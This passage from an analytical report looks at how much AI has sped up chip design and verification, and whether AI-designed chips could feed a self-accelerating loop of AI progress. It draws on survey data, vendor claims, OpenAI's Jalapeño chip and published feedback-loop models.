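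A project can be late even if AI sped it up, because lateness is measured against the project's own schedule. If AI shortens an 18-month project to 14 months, but the manager expected more from the tools and promised the chip in 12, the project will finish two months late.

Verification's share of project time is just as easy to misread. If AI doubled the speed of every step, verification would still take about half the time. If it sped up all of verification 40-fold and nothing else, the share would drop from 49% to about 2%. The share clearly hasn't dropped that far, but a team could have used the time it saved to run more tests.

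### Why outcomes got worse while tools improved

Perhaps AI helps very little. That would fit the shallow use found in the survey, where only 9.0% of participants called AI broadly integrated in their verification work. According to Siemens EDA, the benefits participants report most often are better productivity and faster debugging, but a team can get both on small tasks without finishing its project any sooner. Still, because of the timing issues described above, the outcome figures are not evidence against the agents.

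Siemens EDA prefers the explanation that chips have become harder to verify. Its *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that failures increasingly come from interactions between hardware, firmware, power management and security. A product can fail when all its parts run together under real conditions, even if each block is correct and every test passes. In the 2026 survey, 97% of projects that designed chips for manufacture had at least one embedded processor, so nearly all of them also had software that could go wrong.

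A simple increase in complexity can't fully explain the decline, because chips have always become more complex, and *Five Signals* points out that the success rate stayed within a fairly stable range through most of the past 20 years. The kind of complexity or its pace must have changed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* adds that there aren't enough leading-edge designs to account for the fall in 2024. Foster himself, writing for Siemens EDA, says the data don't establish that any single factor caused the decline. Siemens sells tools for verifying complex systems, so the complexity explanation also suits its business.

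Companies may also use the time they save to do more work. In Siemens EDA's *The Verification Problem Is Changing. Are We Asking the Right Questions* (2026), Foster writes that when engineers become much more productive, they often take on more work instead of doing the same work with fewer people. Several of the vendors' claims fit this pattern. AMD's engineers explored 25% more options, Synopsys promises more coverage as well as more speed, and users of layout tools usually report lower power or a faster chip rather than an earlier tape-out.

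Some firms also design many more chips than they used to. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, while "no one is staffing up to do four times more tape-outs". If that were typical, output per engineer would have risen greatly, and overstretched teams would explain why more chips fail. But Graham was giving his impression from talking to customers, and many of the extra chips may be variants of an existing design, which take much less work.

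The last explanation, that newcomers lower the average, can't account for most of the latest fall. Carmakers, cloud companies and others that used to buy standard chips now design their own. They very likely do worse than experienced firms, and Foster warns that custom silicon is "unforgiving" for companies without experience and disciplined verification. But if experienced firms kept the 2024 success rate of 14.4% and newcomers never succeeded at the first attempt, newcomers would have to run 65% of all projects to bring the average down to 5%. Nothing in the survey's description of its participants suggests that they run that many.

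More complicated systems and larger workloads seem the most plausible main causes of the poor results, with some contribution from newcomers and deliberate early tape-outs. AI may have kept the results from being even worse, but the survey can't show whether it did, because it has no record of how the same projects would have gone without AI.

### What evidence would settle it

Each explanation predicts something different:

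| Explanation | What the data would show if it were right |
|---|---|
| AI helps little | Similar projects take the same number of hours with and without heavy use of AI |
| Designs have become harder | Success rates hold steady among chips of the same type and size |
| Firms spend the savings on more work | Hours for a comparable block fall, but chips per firm, features or test runs rise |
| Newcomers lower the average | Success rates hold steady among firms with several earlier chips |

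Siemens EDA could test the second and fourth predictions if its questionnaire records the size of the design and the firm's experience. But it couldn't learn much about AI from the rate of first-silicon success. If 9% of the 320 chip designers, or about 29 people, had broadly integrated AI, one or two of them would report first-silicon success at the average rate. If AI doubled their chances, three would. A survey would need thousands of participants to detect a difference that small.

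Even a very large survey could mislead, because firms don't adopt AI at random. The companies that use it most tend to have the most money, the best engineers and the chips that are hardest to design. Their money and engineers would make AI look better than it is, while the difficulty of their chips would make it look worse.

Release dates have a similar problem, because a company can release chips more often without finishing any project faster. A company that launches a new chip every year may have three teams that each take three years, and it can shorten the interval by hiring a fourth. Judging AI's effect from release intervals therefore also requires headcounts. Design costs can mislead too, since a project may cost less just because its chip was smaller. More useful data would track the costs of successive chips of the same kind at one company, with pay, software licences and computing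 listed separately.

Chip companies could collect such data themselves, but many don't seem to do so consistently. *Halbleiterunternehmen tätigen hohe KI-Investitionen, doch die Messung der Renditen bleibt eine Herausforderung* (2026), a survey by HTEC, which sells AI engineering services, reports that 38% of participants from the semiconductor industry said they record the benefits of AI mainly case by case, compared with 30% across all industries. Only 28% mainly use a company-wide dashboard. Participants also named missing baselines as an obstacle. For example, a company that didn't record how long debugging took on its last chip can't check a vendor's claim that debugging is now 40% faster.

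A controlled trial would be the most convincing evidence, and it wouldn't require building the same chip twice. A large company could take 60 blocks of similar size and randomly assign half to teams that use an AI agent and half to teams that use ordinary tools. It would record computing costs, engineers' hours (including time spent reviewing the agent's work), and the number of bugs found after each block was declared finished. Sixty blocks would be enough to detect a halving of the hours if the blocks were reasonably alike. The trial would miss failures that appear only when blocks run together, so the company would also have to follow the finished chips through the factory.

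## What does chip design imply for the speed of automating technology development?

Chip design suggests that AI can take over parts of a technical field within a few years while development of the technology speeds up much less. A leading-edge chip takes roughly three years from the start of design to first use. If AI halved the design time, the total would fall to just under two years. Even if design were instant, about nine months would remain. AI and chips improve each other, but with present design tools this feedback is probably too weak to keep accelerating by itself.

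### The feedback argument, link by link

The argument that AI-designed chips could speed up AI has four steps:

1. AI helps engineers design better chips, or design them faster.
2. Better chips supply more computing power for the same money or electricity.
3. More computing power produces more capable AI.
4. More capable AI designs better chips, and the cycle starts again.

If each round brings a bigger or quicker gain than the last, AI's abilities could rise very fast, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

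A weaker version of this loop has existed for decades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips already power better chip-design tools. But people still did most of the research, so faster computers sped up only part of it. The paper argues that AI could be different because it might do a growing share of the research.

The first link holds but is weak so far, because AI brings small savings on single blocks and has not clearly shortened whole projects.

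The third link is easier to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how training compute affects a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of AI models' abilities. Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, and increasing it by 10% adds about 0.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so a chip that was 10% better, and that a developer used for all its training, would add a little over half of that small gain.

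Developers also get much of their extra computing by buying more chips. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally 2024), a set of slides by Nvidia's chief scientist, reports that the computing used to train the largest models grew about 10 million-fold in 12 years, while the speed of a single Nvidia chip grew 5,000-fold. The chip figure is for running finished models, but even if training had sped up as much, more chips and longer training runs would have to supply the remaining 2,000-fold increase.

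This suggests a second loop, in which more capable AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, whether or not AI helped to design them. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening at individual AI companies.

### How much can better design add?

Dally breaks the 5,000-fold gain into five factors. The table gives each one as a multiple and as a number of doublings, which are easier to compare across factors. The last column is this report's judgement, not Dally's, and is based on the tools described in earlier sections.

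| Source of the gain, 2012–2024 | Factor | Doublings | Do present AI design tools affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 32 | 5.0 | Hardly |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | Slightly, where agents propose new logic |
| Manufacturing process | 3 | 1.6 | Slightly, by moving cell libraries to a new process |
| Sparsity (skipping some of the zeros) | 2 | 1.0 | Hardly |
| More silicon per chip | 2 | 1.0 | No |
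| All five together | 4,800 | 12.2 | |

Number formats matter so much because the energy needed to multiply two numbers rises faster than their length. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, an earlier set of slides (Dally, 2023), gives 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers and 0.2 for two 8-bit ones. Nvidia's chips went from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones because AI models turned out to tolerate the rounding.

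Complex instructions also save energy because they do more work for the same overhead. A processor uses about 30 picojoules to fetch an instruction and its data, whatever the instruction does. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third takes only 1.5 picojoules, a twentieth of that overhead. An instruction that multiplies small matrices does so much more arithmetic that the overhead falls to 22% of the energy used for the arithmetic.

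Layout tools don't appear in this list, and they could not have contributed much. The slides show eight Nvidia chips, so there were seven steps between them. If better layout had made chips 10% faster at each step, the total gain would have been 1.95-fold, or about one doubling out of 12, which is as much as sparsity gave. Assuming a 10% gain on a whole chip at every step is generous, because the gains of that size reported for these tools are on single blocks.

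However, number formats, instructions and sparsity are all design ideas, and together they account for 9.6 of the 12.2 doublings. An AI system that could find ideas as good as these would matter far more than one that shortens wires. Two early signs of this are ArchAgent's cache policies, which beat the previous best by a few per cent, and a small circuit change from AlphaEvolve, which Google adopted for a TPU. But both improvements are much smaller than those in Dally's table.

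The table compares peak speeds, even though a 4-bit operation does less than a 32-bit one. Its factors also depend on each other, because large matrix units need the extra transistors that a newer process provides. Dally's threefold gain therefore probably understates how much of the speedup depended on better manufacturing.

Some of these sources will also run out. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave one bit. In his 2023 slides, Dally counted a 1,000-fold gain over ten years. The figure in his 2024 slides is about five times higher because of numbers with fewer bits (twofold), more silicon (twofold) and a better process (1.2-fold). More complex instructions added nothing. The new chip joins two dies, each as large as the factory's equipment can print, so part of the gain comes from using more factory capacity.

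Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about ten times more efficient. At the past rate of roughly one doubling a year, that is a little over three years of progress.

### Three loops with different delays

A loop's effect on AI depends on how strong it is and how long each turn takes. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate three loops:

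| Loop | What AI would have to automate | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | All research on computer hardware | Months to change the factories, and many more to print the chips | About 65% | About a million-fold |
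| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these percentages very rough. The figures apply only if AI has already automated the work in question, and they leave out regulation and war. They don't cover when that automation will happen, so the 65% for chip technology is not the chance that today's tools will start such a loop.

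"Chip technology" is also much wider than chip design, and includes research at Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Design is the quickest part, because a factory can start printing a new design within weeks, while a new ASML machine has to be built and installed first. The million-fold limit also assumes a major change in technology. Davidson and colleagues expect room for about a 100-fold gain within the current kind of chip.

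They expect AI to automate chip technology after software, for three reasons. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to younger ones and never reaches an AI company's training data. The tasks are also more varied, and researchers have to test hardware in the physical world. The first two reasons apply well to chip design, but the third applies only partly, because simulators and sign-off tools can check most of a design before anyone manufactures it. Chip design may therefore be automated well before research on materials and manufacturing.

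### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their model covers the software loop, and the condition is

return to research × r × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic progress divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic progress and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 measures how strongly the capability index responds to better algorithms. The unknown is r, the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. With a return of 1, r must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

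Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which matches 9% compounded over 16 points. At 15% a point, the gain would be about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, but they expect r to keep rising as models improve.

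METR (2026), the AI-risk research organisation where two of the paper's authors work, calls the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. METR adds that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

Cunningham and colleagues leave hardware research to future work, but we can use their formula to get a rough threshold for chips. Davidson and colleagues report that each doubling of hardware research inputs has historically come with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. With a return of 5 instead of 1, r would need to exceed 1/(5 × 6.5), or about 3% per point. The true threshold is higher, because those inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as people's thinking, and because returns shrink near physical limits. With a return of 2, the threshold would be about 8%.

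Even 3% per point is probably more than AI has achieved in chip research. At that rate, AI would have raised the whole field's productivity by about 60% over the same 16 points. Fujitsu reports gains of 10–30%, and only for writing RTL. If everyone in chip research had gained 30%, including the scientists who develop new manufacturing processes, that would be 1.7% per point. AMD claims that its productivity doubled, which would be 4.4% per point, but that is one company's unexplained figure.

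So the chip loop is probably not self-sustaining today, but the threshold could be low. If AI came to help chip researchers as much as Anthropic's engineers say it helps them, the loop would pass even the 8% threshold.

Progress might still accelerate only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one component until another limits overall progress. They also note that some components have low ceilings. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Layout probably has a low ceiling too, because engineers have been improving conventional placement software for decades. Architecture may have a much higher one.

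### How long one turn of the chip loop takes

Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and 12 to manufacture and test. Halving the design time shortens the total from 36 months to 24, so the project runs 1.5 times as fast. Even if design took no time, manufacturing and testing would still take 12 months.

Published figures are similar. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts design time at 18–36 months for 5- and 3-nanometre chips, with a midpoint of 27. Sequoia has a reason to choose high figures because it invests in a company that wants to shorten this time. But HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives a similar range of two to three years from concept to tape-out.

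Wong and colleagues estimate that the first chips come back 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out. The company then has to test them and manufacture enough to use, which seems to take about six months for OpenAI's new chip, Jalapeño. *OpenAI launches first in-house AI chip in partnership with Broadcom* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that samples were running in the lab in June 2026 and that OpenAI planned the first deployment by the end of the year. The total time from tape-out to first deployment is therefore about nine months. A second manufacturing attempt adds 6 to 12 months, or 9 at the midpoint.

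| Design time | Total if the first chip works | Total with a second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 27 months (today's midpoint) | 36 months | 45 months |
| 13.5 months (half) | 22.5 months | 31.5 months |
| 9 months (Jalapeño) | 18 months | 27 months |
| None | 9 months | 18 months |

The right-hand column is closer to what usually happens, since only 5% of chip designers in Siemens EDA's 2026 survey reported first-silicon success. The column somewhat overstates the delay in the lower rows, because a team that designs faster could also repair a fault faster. But AI that prevented the fault would save about nine months, two-thirds as much as halving the design time would save.

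After the first working chip, the owner still has to make enough new chips to matter and train a model on them before the loop is complete. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist, plus three months for training. The full loop would then take 51 months today, or 24 months if design were instant. The software loop could run eight times in those 24 months. Developers could shorten the wait by giving new chips to their largest training runs first.

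Having several teams work at once gives customers a steadier supply of new chips but doesn't shorten the time from a new idea to a finished chip. If a new AI model produces a better architecture, teams that are about to tape out can't use it, so it has to wait for a project that is just starting.

### Factories, memory and power

Faster design also does little to increase the supply of chips. A new factory takes years to build, and if the existing ones are full, a company that finishes its design a year early may only join the queue for manufacturing sooner. Better design can help by making chips smaller, so that more fit on each silicon wafer.

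Memory is a separate limit. In Dally's 2023 slides, reading a 32-bit number from ordinary external memory takes about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it, so a faster processor often waits for data. AI chips therefore use expensive stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

OpenAI plans to deploy the chip in data centres that draw gigawatts of power. One gigawatt would run at most 1.4 million of these chips at 700 watts each, before counting the power used by cooling and networks. Those chips would need about 300 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which AI design tools can't manufacture.

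Power limits are also tightening. Dally reports a 5,000-fold gain in speed but only a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, which implies that the newest chip draws four times as much power as the one from 2012. Some communities resist new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

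A shortage of power makes efficient design more valuable, though. If a site can't get more electricity, cutting each chip's power use by 8% lets the owner run 8.7% more chips. This may be the best argument for today's layout tools, because a small saving on each chip adds up across the whole data centre. But the owner gets this gain only once per design and still has to buy the extra chips.

These limits also affect the software loop, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments. If AI produced many more ideas than developers could test, progress would again depend on chips.

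### OpenAI's nine-month chip

Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run language models, is the most striking recent case of fast chip design. TSMC reportedly manufactures it. In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI says the chip went from design to production in nine months, "accelerated by OpenAI's models". Avcıoğlu describes the same nine months as the time from initial design to tape-out. This is a more modest claim because tape-out comes before production.

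Nine months is about three or four times as fast as the usual two to three years. The chip seems to work. According to Tom's Hardware, samples run at 1.7 gigahertz in OpenAI's labs, and OpenAI says Jalapeño beats Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on performance per watt and response speed. All of these figures come from OpenAI.

HotHardware reports that the models helped with layout and optimisation, but we don't know how many engineering hours this saved or how long the project would have taken without AI. There are other good reasons for the speed. Broadcom has long experience and did much of the physical design work. The chip serves one main purpose, and OpenAI could write software for it alone, whereas Nvidia has to support thousands of customers. Also, "initial design" may exclude months of earlier planning that the usual two to three years include.

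AI would have had to shorten a 30-month project by 70% to explain the whole difference. Debugging is one of the most time-consuming tasks AI is used for, and the best available estimate is that using AI for it saves 6–9% of the schedule. AI probably contributed, but an experienced partner and a narrower task likely explain more of the difference.

HotHardware reports that the next version of OpenAI's chip is due in 2028, with yearly updates after that, so OpenAI has not moved to a new chip every nine months either. It may be planning a much more ambitious second chip, but the schedule fits the view that design time is only one of several factors that determine how often a company can replace its hardware.

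Jalapeño would be much more useful as evidence for other companies if OpenAI published a log of which tasks its models did, how long engineers spent checking that work, and how long Broadcom spent on the same tasks for its previous chip.

### Ricursive Intelligence

One start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, has based its business plan on the feedback argument. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, AlphaChip's lead authors, launched it in December 2025 with $35 million from investors led by Sequoia. Less than two months later it raised another $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). Lightspeed led that round, and Nvidia's investment arm took part.

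Goldie says that hardware dictates the pace of AI progress. In a statement published in Pulse 2.0's *Ricursive Intelligence*, she says the company aims to speed up chip design and "ultimately to use AI to design its own silicon substrate". Radical Ventures, another investor, says in its own page, *Ricursive Intelligence*, that the company will cut development "from years to weeks".

If design took only a month, the table above implies that a chip would still need about 10 months to reach first use, or 19 with a second attempt. That would be 2.4 to 3.6 times as fast as today, a huge commercial advantage but a much smaller speedup than "years to weeks" suggests.

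A large cut in design costs might matter more than the time saved. Sequoia Capital puts the cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600–650 million, 50–70% of which goes on human labour. Only companies that sell or use enormous numbers of chips can afford this. In Sequoia's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Ricursive's founders describe a move from "fabless" companies, which design chips but have no factory, to "designless" ones, which would have custom chips without a design team.

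This could be important because, according to Dally's 2023 slides, hardware with special data types and operations can be 10 to 1,000 times as efficient as a general processor. A company that now runs an unusual program on standard chips might gain far more from a mediocre custom chip than from a standard chip with a perfect layout. AI would then create chips that nobody would otherwise have designed. However, AI's largest workloads already run on specialised chips, so most of these gains would go to other uses of computing and would contribute less to the feedback loop.

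The funding shows that informed investors think the plan could work, but it isn't evidence that the plan does work. The founders' record is also mixed. Google uses AlphaChip to design its own chips, but the program did poorly against simulated annealing in public tests.

### Is chip design a good precedent?

Several features make chip design unusually easy to automate. Nearly all the work is digital, so an AI system can do it without a robot or a laboratory. Simulators, proof tools and timing checks can score most results, which gives a learning program a measurable goal and catches many mistakes. The industry has spent half a century building these tools. Because most chip companies buy design software from the same three vendors, a useful feature can spread quickly.

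Other features of chip design slow automation. Mistakes are very expensive, so engineers check AI's work carefully. Outsiders have little training data because designs are secret, and customers have little independent evidence about the tools because licences are restrictive. AI layout tools went on sale in 2020, yet few teams have integrated AI broadly into their verification work.

Ordinary software has the same advantages as chip design without most of the obstacles. Developers can train models on a vast amount of public code, tests run in seconds, and a company can often fix a bug the day a customer reports it. AI should therefore spread faster in software than it has in chip design, and a forecaster who generalized from chips to all digital work would be too pessimistic.

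Simulation can replace less of the testing in drug development than in chip design. AI can propose a molecule on a computer, but no simulator can replace a trial in patients. If, for illustration, the trials took six years and the earlier research took four, instant research would shorten the total only from ten years to six. Most physical technologies, such as batteries and aircraft, also depend on slow tests that a computer can only partly replace. Their development as a whole will probably take longer to speed up than chip design, even if AI does the computer work just as well.

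The six years since 2020 may be a poor guide to the next six, though, because language models couldn't run design tools for most of that time. The older layout tools can't take on new kinds of tasks, but an agent that learns to debug RTL may soon be able to write a testbench too. Chip design is a better guide to what delays adoption: integrating AI with other tools, checking its work and coming to trust it. Better models can speed up all three, but a company still needs at least one full project to find out whether it can rely on them.

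### A fast and a slow forecast

The best case for a fast forecast starts with the fact that design ideas produced a large share of past gains. If agents become good at architecture, they could find new design ideas without waiting for a better manufacturing process. Agents have improved quickly at writing RTL, and companies can run thousands of them at once. Hardware research has historically given high returns, so even a moderate increase in effort could speed up progress. If other companies matched Jalapeño's nine months, a typical leading-edge chip would reach first use in 18 months instead of 36.

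Davidson and colleagues describe an even faster scenario, in which AI software improves greatly within months and the resulting systems then find ways to shorten the delays in chip factories. The nine months after tape-out would no longer be a fixed limit. This scenario depends on the software loop, so today's chip-design tools provide little evidence for or against it.

The slow forecast relies more on what has already happened. AI has brought small savings, and few teams use it throughout their work. Suppose AI cuts design time by 10% over the next few years, slightly more than the estimate for debugging alone. Design would take about 24 months instead of 27, and the whole cycle 33 instead of 36. Much of the benefit might go into more features or more kinds of chip, as seems to have happened so far. Number formats would approach their limit, and growth in computing would depend mainly on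 money, factories and electricity.

Published forecasts for AI research give a rough comparison, although they don't cover chip design. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance that growth in effective computing would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Effective computing combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

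If Davidson and colleagues are right that AI will automate chip technology after software, forecasts for chips should be later than these. A forecast of fully automated chip design by 2028 would need additional support, such as evidence that agents can verify a whole system, not just its blocks.

The slow forecast has better support for the next two or three years, because companies have already begun designing many of the chips due in that time and can use new agents only for the remaining steps. After that, the range of plausible speeds is much wider, because the speed depends on whether agents learn to do architecture and whole-chip verification. An early sign that the fast forecast is right would be several companies reporting shorter times from the start of design to volume production, for chips of similar size and with no more engineers than before.
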